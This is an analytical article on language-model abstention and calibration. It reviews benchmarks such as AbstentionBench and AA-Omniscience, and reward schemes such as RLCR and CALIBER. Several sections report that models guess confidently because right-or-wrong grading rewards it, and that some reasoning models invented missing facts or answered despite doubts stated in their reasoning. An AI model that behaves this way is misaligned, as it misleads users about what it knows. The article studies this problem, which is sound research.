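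The argument has no bearing on abstention either. Log loss includes no penalty for misleading a user and no option to decline, and Chow's rule needs both. Suppose a base model asked for the capital of Georgia puts 55% on Tbilisi and 45% on Atlanta, and that people mean the country and the state in those proportions. The model is perfectly calibrated, but every sampled answer will name one of the two cities without mentioning the other. The model treats "I don't know" like any other string and gives it a probability that reflects how often people write it after similar questions. People who don't know the answer usually write nothing, so that probability may well be low, and more training text would only help the model estimate it more precisely.

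## The view that scale does not teach models to abstain

Log loss may not teach a base model to abstain, but post-training could in principle teach a larger model to use its knowledge to abstain better. Researchers who think scale does not help base their case mainly on tests of assistants.

The view drew wide attention in 2024 with *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024), which compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. The larger and more heavily post-trained models got more questions right, but they also avoided fewer questions, and many of the extra answers were wrong. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its newest models belong to the GPT-4 generation. Later benchmarks test abstention more directly and on a wider range of questions.

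### How AbstentionBench works

Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets on abstention, refusal and uncertainty, and kept those in which declining was the right response to at least some questions. Their benchmark has 20 datasets and over 35,000 unanswerable questions. It also includes answerable questions to test whether a model declines when it shouldn't.

Three of the datasets are altered versions of popular math and science tests. The researchers took problems that state some facts before the final question and made a copy of each without those facts. For example, a problem might read "A baker makes 40 loaves and sells them for $3 each. How much does she earn?" The altered version would contain only "How much does she earn?" A model that answers $120 to the original should ask for the missing numbers when given the altered version.

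The 20 models include GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama and Qwen, all from 2025 or earlier. Because a model can decline in many ways, the researchers used another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to classify whether each response was an abstention. It was 88% accurate on a sample of hand-labelled responses.

An error rate of 12% matters when the main finding is that size makes almost no difference. Suppose the judge mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of definite answers. If a model's true abstention recall is r, its measured recall will be

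0.88r + 0.12(1 − r) = 0.12 + 0.76r.

A true improvement of 10 percentage points would then appear as 7.6 points, so the judge's errors could hide a small benefit of size but not a large one. The errors are probably not spread this evenly, because the formula gives a measured recall of 12% even for a model that never abstains, yet some models scored close to zero on one dataset. The judge is also the smallest model in the size comparison, so it graded its own responses.

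### The effect of size

Kirichenko and colleagues compared Llama assistants with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They subtracted the 8-billion-parameter model's recall from each larger model's and averaged the differences over all the datasets. The average was close to zero, even though the largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. Among models from different companies, the large proprietary ones tended to rank near the top, but Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters was among the best on average, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama was not far behind.

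An average close to zero could hide gains on some datasets and losses on others. The relationship between accuracy and abstention gives some evidence of this. More accurate models abstained better on the altered GSM8K problems but worse on FreshQA, whose answers had changed since the models' training. A capable model may be better at detecting that a math problem has no numbers in it, while a model that has learned more facts has more outdated answers to give. The average is therefore good evidence that larger models don't abstain better in general, but it can't rule out an effect of size on particular kinds of question.

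### Results on undecided cases

Four of the benchmark's six scenarios correspond to the four kinds of undecided case.

| Scenario | What it contains | Kind of case | How models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Questions with no documented, commonly agreed answer | Undecided: nobody knows | Well, with almost perfect recall on one dataset |
| Subjective | Questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience | Undecided: people disagree | Poorly and unevenly |
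| Underspecified context | Problems that lack a key detail | Undecided: missing information | Poorly and unevenly |
| Underspecified intent | Questions that leave the user's meaning unclear | Undecided: ambiguous wording | Poorly |
| False premise | Questions that assume something untrue | Calls for a correction | Poorly and unevenly |
| Stale | Questions about events after training | Unknown fact | Poorly |

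Models did well on only one of the four kinds. Recall was near-perfect on Known Unknowns, a task from BIG-Bench, but almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with incomplete information about the patient.

The difference may come from what people write. When a question is famous for having no answer, many web pages state that nobody knows, so a model can learn to say so by predicting the next token. No such pages exist for a question that leaves out the weight of one particular dog. Textbook problems also nearly always include the numbers needed to solve them, so a model sees many problems followed by answers and few followed by a request for more information. Kirichenko and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, text teaches abstention where it contains examples of abstention, and adding more ordinary text would do little for the other three kinds of undecided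 case.

### The effect of post-training

The strongest evidence that something other than size controls abstention comes from comparisons that hold the base model fixed. Kirichenko and colleagues tested checkpoints from Tülu 3, an openly documented project that post-trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model in three stages. The first stage trained the model to imitate example responses, the second used preferences between pairs of responses, and the third used reinforcement learning on math and instruction-following tasks whose answers a program can check.

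Abstention recall improved during the first two stages in most scenarios, then fell in the last stage. The exception was underspecified context, where recall dropped sharply during the first stage and ended below the base model's. The researchers suggest that the example responses covered too few questions of this kind, but they did not test this by retraining the model with more of them. They found a consistent pattern in 70-billion-parameter models.

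This experiment does vary data, but it uses post-training examples rather than pretraining text. It shows that adding post-training data can increase or decrease abstention, depending on what the examples contain.

Training a model to reason at length before answering had a larger effect. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the assistants they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. Each pair shares its architecture and pretraining, so neither can explain the difference. Abstention fell even on math and science questions, where reasoning training is supposed to help and where s1.1 did become more accurate. When a problem lacked some of the necessary facts, the reasoning models often made them up and solved the resulting problem.

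Letting s1.1 reason for longer did not improve its abstention. The researchers cut off its reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with length, but abstention stayed flat on the altered GSM8K problems and got worse on another set of unanswerable math problems. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then answered anyway without mentioning it. This suggests that they fail to abstain partly because of how they have learned to respond, and not only because they fail to detect problems. One explanation is that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for declining to answer.

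Both ordinary and reasoning models also abstained more, with no significant loss of precision, when the researchers added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) describing the situations in which a model should not answer. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. They may be right, because the prompt describes the same situations that the test covers. But the improvement does show that part of the failure was default behaviour, since a model that could not recognise any of these cases would not have improved.

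Plaut and colleagues' results on discrimination and cut-offs suggest the same for questions with settled answers. Larger models may therefore learn much of what they need to abstain well, but not use it unless a developer or user tells them to.

### Knowledge and hallucination in AA-Omniscience

The other main source of evidence is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded or revised ambiguous ones, so each has a single correct answer. The benchmark therefore covers facts a model may not know, but no undecided cases.

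Models answer without web search or other tools. The instructions tell them that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. Another language model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Writing c, p, i and a for the numbers of these four grades, the main score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

and the hallucination rate is

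Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. For example, a model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 45 wrong and declines 15 has a hallucination rate of 45/60, or 75%, even though it got fewer than half of the questions wrong. Its index is −5.

The two measures reward different behaviour. The index adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so Chow's threshold is 50%. Suppose a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. If it answers them all, it gets about 60 right and 40 wrong, for an index of 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. If it declines them all, both are zero. A low hallucination rate may therefore show only that a model is very cautious, not that it has good judgement about when to abstain.

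Among models with downloadable weights, Jackson and colleagues found a clear positive association between parameter count and accuracy, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall with size. The pattern was similar among proprietary models, whose sizes are mostly secret. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, respectively. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%.

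Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, cites Llama 3.1 405B as an example of a model that scored better on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese model. Llama's hallucination rate was 51%, among the lower rates at the time. The same model had shown no appreciable advantage over smaller Llama models on AbstentionBench, so its good result here is probably due more to how Meta trained its assistants than to its size.

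*Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev, gives a more striking example from later models. It reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 94%, while GLM-5.2, with less than half as many parameters, had a rate of 28%. The post attributes high rates to training on large volumes of factual text, which supposedly teaches a model always to have an answer. The comparison can't support that explanation, because the two models come from different companies and the figures don't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effects of the many other differences in their training.

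On the benchmark's original questions, accuracy rose from 39% for GPT-5 to 57% for GPT-5.5 in Artificial Analysis' results. The hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%, with the 86% figure reported by arrowtsx.dev. These numbers imply that wrong answers fell from about 49 in every 100 questions to about 37 because GPT-5.5 knew more of the answers. It was no more likely to decline when it didn't know one, so the figures don't suggest that it had become better at recognising its limits.

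### Current frontier figures

Since then some developers have reduced hallucination rates enormously. The table shows the best results at three points.

| Questions | Lowest hallucination rate | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, November 2025 | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) |
| Version 1, when GPT-5.5 led on accuracy | 17% (Grok 4.20) | 57% (GPT-5.5) |
| Version 1.1, since October 2026 | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

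The last row is from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard. Voss (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives the more precise figure and adds that it was the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to 4.2% of the questions it failed to get right, not 4.2% of all questions. Since its accuracy was at least 45%, it answered at most about 2 in every 100 questions wrongly.

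Version 1.1 is not directly comparable with the original. Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions by dropping those that had become too easy and those it had already published. It also added new questions, corrected others and changed the grading model. Dropping easy questions should affect the hallucination rate less than accuracy, because the rate excludes questions that a model gets right. The changes to the questions cannot explain how far the rate fell for Google's models. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was over three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which implies a rate of roughly 80% or more for Gemini 2.5 Pro. About a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4%.

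A frontier model can now decline nearly all the questions it would otherwise get wrong, while still answering many correctly. Language models can therefore admit ignorance, at least on factual questions with settled answers, contrary to the more pessimistic reading of the earlier results.

But the narrower claim that scale does not produce this behaviour still holds. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, 79%, and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. The gap between the two implies that it answers about 12 questions in 100 wrongly. As it fails to get 21 in 100 right, its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, so when it doesn't know something, it guesses more often than it declines. Nor does a low rate require a large model. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis'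 leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest, at 1%.

A small model that knows little can still reach a very low rate by declining almost every question, so these results do not show that small models are good at telling what they know from what they don't. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is more impressive because it combines a low rate with substantial accuracy.

### Whether more data can take the credit

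None of this evidence isolates the effect of the amount of training data. AbstentionBench compares three Llama models with different parameter counts, and if they were trained on the same text, the comparison is not evidence about data. The comparisons in AA-Omniscience do not separate the effects of model size and training text from those of each company's other choices. Small models can be trained on a lot of text, so a low hallucination rate in a model with 1.7 billion parameters is evidence that a model can learn to abstain without many parameters, but not that it can do so without much data.

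For the same reason, nobody can attribute the recent fall in hallucination rates to more training text. Artificial Analysis doesn't report how much text each model was trained on or how its developer post-trained it.

Post-training is the more likely cause of the fall. The best models from different companies now have hallucination rates ranging from 4% to roughly 57%, though all of these companies presumably train on vast amounts of text. If pretraining text were the main cause, rates should have fallen at all the leading companies as their models gained knowledge, but the rate rose slightly between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The controlled comparisons by Kirichenko and colleagues also show that post-training alone can change abstention substantially. This evidence is only circumstantial for Gemini 4 Carbon, because Google could also have changed the pretraining data, for example by adding text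 in which people admit they don't know something.

The view is therefore well supported as a practical claim about how developers have scaled their models. For years they increased parameters and training text together, and the resulting models knew more but did not reliably abstain more often. These benchmarks do not test how adding data by itself affects abstention.

The frontier figures also leave out undecided cases, because AA-Omniscience excludes ambiguous questions by design. A model trained to say "I don't know" when its confidence is low might still confidently answer one reading of an ambiguous question, so a hallucination rate of 4% on settled facts doesn't mean that a model will ask for the dog's weight. AbstentionBench does cover ambiguous questions, but its results are for much older models.

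### Labels that expire

A benchmark that rewards abstention needs somebody to decide which questions have no known answer, and those questions can later become answerable. In 2023, the right response to "Who will win the 2024 US presidential election?" was that nobody knew yet. A model trained in 2025 should say Donald Trump. Open problems in mathematics can also be solved, though nobody knows in advance when. A list of unanswerable questions from 1990 could have included whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but Andrew Wiles proved it a few years later.

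If a question labeled "unknown" has since been answered, AbstentionBench counts a correct answer as a failure, because its judge checks only whether the model abstained. Newer models would be the most likely to lose points this way, since they have usually learned from more recent text. Someone who ran an old benchmark on new models could then conclude that abstention was getting worse when the models had merely learned the answers.

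The collections most at risk are those that record what people do not know, such as Known Unknown Questions, one of the datasets in AbstentionBench. FreshQA needs even more care because Kirichenko and colleagues counted its questions as unanswerable if the answer had changed since the latest training cut-off among the models they tested. That rule suited their 20 models, but a later model may have seen the new answers in training, so anyone who tests it has to relabel the questions.

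Expired labels are unlikely to explain the original findings, however. They would be expected to cause the most trouble on the "answer unknown" questions, but models did well on those. The Llama assistants in the size comparison also came out within months of each other, so an expired label would have affected them all similarly. And a question that can't be answered because it omits a dog's weight stays unanswerable over time. Expired labels are a more serious problem when tracking abstention over several years, because the labels and the models both change in that time.

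### The cost of abstaining too often

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero in AA-Omniscience, but it would be useless. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it would have had an index of 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models they tested. The most cautious of these attempted 42% of the questions, and every other model attempted at least 65%.

They suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer. A model would then do best by answering whenever its confidence was above one third. A model that answered everything and got half the questions right would score 25 instead of 0, while a model that declined everything would still score 0.

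Artificial Analysis has since taken a different approach in its overall index of model ability. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. A model that declined every question would get the full 5%. To match that score, a model that always answered and got no partial credit would need 50% accuracy, because its hallucination rate would be 100%. The index therefore rewards abstention quite generously, though no model could reach the top by declining everything.

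How cautious a model should be depends on how much harm a mistake does, as a comparison between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 shows. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores on the leaderboard, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon can therefore score no higher than 64, and given its low hallucination rate, its accuracy is at most about 66%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives at least 13 more right answers than Carbon but also about 10 more wrong ones. Fable 5.2 is the better choice if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Carbon becomes better once the harm is somewhere between 1 and 4 times the benefit, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy. Fable 5.2's extra answers may be worth the risk for someone settling a bet, but a pharmacist checking a dose would probably prefer Carbon.

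Abstaining too often causes a similar problem in undecided cases. An assistant that asked which Georgia the user meant during a conversation about Tbilisi would be annoying, and one that asked for clarification before every answer would soon lose its users. The models in AbstentionBench generally abstained too little. Their precision was high and stayed high when the system prompt raised their recall, so they could have abstained considerably more often before unnecessary abstentions became a serious problem.

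## The view that the scoring of answers matters more than the amount of data

A model may guess when it doesn't know an answer because guessing earns a higher score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is the main reason hallucinations persist after post-training. Other researchers have tested a closely related idea by training the same model on the same questions with different rewards. Their experiments are the best evidence that scoring can change calibration without more data.

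### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of correctly guessing the year a village school opened. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 10 points and gives about 90 wrong answers, while one that always admits ignorance gives no wrong answers but scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstention is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the possible answers.

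Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates each response from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts. Developers compare models on such benchmarks, so they are likely to end up favouring models that guess. Adding a few tests for hallucination would not help much, because a model that guesses would still beat an otherwise identical honest one on the other benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing how the mainstream benchmarks score answers.

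Under their proposal, the instructions for each question would state a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, a model with probability p of being right can expect

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering. This is positive only when p is above 75%. (The earlier example of Chow's rule gives the same threshold, because its costs of 0, 1 and 4 are these scores subtracted from 1.) In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. Kalai and colleagues' text gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. A researcher can check this by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a number.

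This argument does not depend on the amount of training data. More data might raise the chance of guessing the school's opening year from 10% to 30%, but guessing scores better on average than abstaining in both cases. Data can reduce the number of questions a model cannot answer, but it cannot make abstaining score better than guessing on the rest. A penalty for errors can do that, even if the model learns no new facts.

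However, the argument only shows what a model should do to maximise its score. It doesn't show that benchmarks have caused developers to build models that guess, though there is some circumstantial evidence that they have. The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, fell sharply within about a year of its launch. Developers may have been responding to the benchmark, but they had other reasons to want fewer wrong answers. The effect of training rewards is easier to study, because researchers can change the reward while keeping everything else the same.

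### A reward for accurate confidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model works through a problem and gives an answer, and a program awards 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose an alternative called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model also states its confidence q, and its reward is

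correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. The subtracted term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 60% confidence, it scores 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, which averages 0.36. If it reports 100% confidence, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, which averages 0.20. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, it would average 0.60 whatever confidence it reported.

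Under this reward, a model scores higher by giving an answer with an honest 60% confidence than by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The honest answer earns 0.36 on average, and the deliberate mistake earns 0. If the reward consisted only of the Brier term, the deliberate mistake would be the best policy, because it would lose nothing and the honest answer would lose 0.24 on average. The deliberate mistake would also score higher if log loss replaced the Brier term, because the honest answer would then earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward encourages both accuracy and calibration, and that a similar guarantee holds for other proper scores with bounded penalties.

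Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, show how this reward follows from Kalai and colleagues' penalties. They rescale the points so that, for a user with threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1. The best policy is still to answer only above t. Now suppose that users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and that the model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below the user's threshold. Its average score over all users is

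2q × correctness − q²,

which is the RLCR reward written differently. Training on it therefore prepares a model for every threshold at once.

Wu and colleagues also tried a more direct method. They gave a model Kalai and colleagues' instruction with a randomly chosen threshold for each training question, and rewarded it accordingly. The model hardly adjusted its abstention rate to the threshold, and abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty. The trial was preliminary, covering 60 training steps, and Kalai and colleagues had proposed the instruction for tests rather than for training. But the result suggests that even a sensible scoring rule can fail if the model can't easily learn from it.

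### Experiments that change only the reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They trained one version with right-or-wrong rewards and another with RLCR, then repeated the comparison with 15,000 math problems. Wu and colleagues used the same reward to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant on math problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems.

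Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, extended the idea by asking a model for its confidence both before and after it reasons. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the target for its confidence before reasoning is 60%. The target after reasoning depends on the particular solution the model reached, and is 100% if that solution is right and 0% if it is wrong. They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on about 30,000 math problems. The table gives the results for the confidence stated after reasoning.

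| Calibration reward and model | Test | Accuracy: right-or-wrong → calibration reward | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, 7B, trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| RLCR, 7B, trained on HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| RLCR, 7B, trained on math | Math | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| RLCR, 7B, trained on math | Five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
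| Brier-type reward, 4B | BeyondAIME | 36.1% → 39.5% | 0.56 → 0.18 (smoothed) | 0.79 → 0.90 |
| CALIBER, 7B | Math | 78.9% → 78.0% | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.81 |
| CALIBER, 30B | Math | 83.3% → 81.7% | 0.16 → 0.02 | 0.53 → 0.80 |
| CALIBER, 7B | TriviaQA | 64.5% → 63.0% | 0.32 → 0.08 | 0.67 → 0.81 |
| CALIBER, 30B | TriviaQA | 57.4% → 57.0% | 0.42 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.86 |

The calibration reward reduced the ECE by more than half in almost every row, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.6 percentage points. Both models in each comparison had the same pretraining and practised on the same questions, so differences in data cannot explain the improvement. Model size seems to matter much less. Under right-or-wrong rewards, Finlay and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.16 on math, compared with 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Changing the smaller model's reward brought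 its ECE down to 0.03. (The two models have different architectures, so this is only a rough comparison.)

After ordinary reinforcement learning, with right-or-wrong rewards, the model got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, as one would expect if it reported nearly 100% confidence in everything. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* quotes Isha Puri, a lead author of the RLCR paper, as saying that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. This is true of the unfamiliar datasets, where the ECE rose from 0.40 for the base model to 0.46, but on HotpotQA the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model became more accurate.

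Damani and colleagues' ordinary model was not trained to state its confidence before being tested on it, so the comparison may be unfair to it. But prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first made little difference, reducing its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis. Finlay and colleagues avoid the problem by teaching all their models to report confidence in the required format before the main training begins.

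CALIBER's advantage over RLCR is less certain than the advantage of both over right-or-wrong rewards. In Finlay and colleagues' own tests on math, CALIBER had an ECE of 0.028 with the smaller model and 0.022 with the larger one, compared with 0.092 and 0.029 for RLCR. They chose which checkpoint of each model to report using the math test questions, which probably makes all the math figures somewhat optimistic. On the three other datasets, where the results don't have this problem, CALIBER had a lower ECE than RLCR for both models. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes another extension, which uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

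### Why right-or-wrong training leaves models overconfident

The loss of calibration during post-training has been known since OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues reprint its charts for multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and became much less so after reinforcement learning. The argument from local loss optimality explains why this can happen, but the charts alone can't show which part of post-training was responsible.

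Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, working with Amazon, ran a more controlled comparison in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on two tasks, answering multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and deciding whether a message was safe, with 500 examples of each. They trained some models with supervised fine-tuning, which minimises log loss on the correct label, and others with reinforcement learning using right-or-wrong rewards. The table shows the ECE in percentage points, using the probability of the token that states the decision as the confidence.

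| Training | CommonsenseQA: 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Safety: 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.9 | 21.0 | 16.8 | 16.2 | 24.3 | 17.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.4 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | 24.4 | 17.0 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| Rewards with calibration term | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Reinforcement learning produced models that were about 3 percentage points more accurate on average, but supervised fine-tuning produced far better calibrated ones. Reinforcement learning lowered the ECE mainly by raising accuracy, and its models still gave most of their answers a probability close to 100%.

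To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the models before fine-tuning. Depending on the model and task, between 95% and almost 100% of the responses gave the final decision a probability above 99%. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that a model already produces, so it had almost no cautious ones to strengthen. The researchers then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different answer. The model switched its answer in at least 92% of cases and was still almost certain. The probability of the final decision therefore seems to measure how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right.

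This finding also complicates the comparison, because the two groups differed in more than their scoring. The models with supervised fine-tuning answered immediately, while those with reinforcement learning reasoned first. The result might also depend on how confidence is measured. Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement between sampled answers and found some reasoning models underconfident. The last row of the table is better evidence for the effect of scoring, since the models in that row also reasoned first. Yaldiz and colleagues added a term that pushes the probabilities of the options towards equality when the answer is wrong and leaves the model confident when it is right. This lowered the ECE in all six cases, though accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 2.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model.

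### Stated confidence in recent frontier models

Earlier studies generally found that assistants were overconfident when they stated their confidence in words or numbers, but this is no longer true of every frontier model. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 language models in September 2026 on tasks such as identifying emotions, political stances and misinformation. They compared these models with Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each. Jev's developer, TypeSafe, describes its training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but has not published the method.

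Ibrahim and Zaki expected Jev to be better calibrated than all the language models. It beat 16 of them, with a median ECE of 0.157 over 15 tasks, but three Claude models did much better just by stating a number from 0 to 100. Their median ECEs were 0.066 for Opus 5, 0.073 for Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5. Other recent models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, both at 0.233.

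Ibrahim and Zaki suggest two explanations. One is that frontier post-training increasingly rewards accurate self-assessment, while Jev learned from commercial decisions that have little in common with social science. The other is that a more capable model has less uncertainty to misstate. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median score for the labels but an ECE of 0.189. Differences in post-training more plausibly explain the gap between companies, but this is a guess because the study does not describe Anthropic's rewards.

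The size of the Claude models' lead also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. With bins that each hold the same number of answers, Sonnet 5's median ECE rises to 0.156, about the same as Jev's, while Opus 5 still leads at 0.089. Opus 5 was well calibrated on most tasks, but not all. When it judged the level of empathy in replies to people seeking support, it was right 39% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and had an ECE of 0.51.

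### What a scoring rule cannot supply

A scoring rule can encourage a model to report the information it has about its chance of being right, but it can't guarantee that the model has much. The expected reward in RLCR is p² − (q − p)², where p is the model's chance of being right and q is the confidence it reports. Honest reporting removes the second term, but the first depends on how good the model's answers are. A model with a 60% chance of being right on every question can receive at most 0.36 on average. If it could identify half of the questions as ones where its chance was 90%, and the rest as ones where it was 30%, it could receive (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45 with the same overall accuracy, but it would need some signal that separates the two groups.

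Finlay and colleagues found calibration without such a signal when they trained one version of the 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before reasoning. Its ECE on math was 0.023, almost as good as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508. The model had apparently learned to report roughly its average accuracy on every question, like Model A in the first section.

Ibrahim and Zaki got a similar result without retraining. They used three tasks to fit a single number for each model that rescales all of its stated confidences, then applied it to the other 15 tasks. The median ECE of Llama 4 Scout fell from 0.312 to 0.060, slightly better than Opus 5's original figure. The correction turned a stated confidence of 90% into about 57%, and 99% into about 63%. This brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy on average, but did not make its right answers any easier to tell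 from its wrong ones.

In other cases, the model already has a useful signal of whether its answers are correct, and the reward trains it to report that signal. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' ordinary model almost always stated the same confidence, but its answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR did better, with 0.68 compared with 0.60, so training with the new reward may have improved the signal as well as the reporting.

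It is harder to say how much of this signal comes from data. Wu and colleagues tested their math-trained model on SimpleQA's factual questions. Its accuracy stayed at about 6%, but its smoothed calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Practice on math problems therefore made the model better at judging its answers to factual questions without teaching it the facts. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. That conclusion is too strong, because an error of 0.46 is still very large. GPT-5, which got 44% of the questions right, had an error of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.84.

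GPT-5's better results may be partly due to its size, its post-training or its broader knowledge, since a model that has learned many facts may detect more easily when one is missing. The evidence suggests that scoring strongly affects whether models report their uncertainty honestly. It does not show that scoring matters more than data for the quality of the underlying uncertainty signal, because none of these experiments varied the amount of pretraining data.

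### Whether better rewards help with undecided cases

All of these rewards need an answer key. Damani and colleagues' proof assumes that each answer has some probability of being correct, and doesn't distinguish ignorance from uncertainty in the question itself. Kalai and colleagues explicitly exclude ambiguous questions from their definition of an error. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, but gets an answer about cellphones. A grader who sees only the question and the answer can't tell that anything is wrong.

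For questions that nobody can answer, a developer can mark "nobody knows" as the correct response. Right-or-wrong grading then works well because abstaining earns the point. The difficulty is finding and labelling such questions and keeping the labels up to date.

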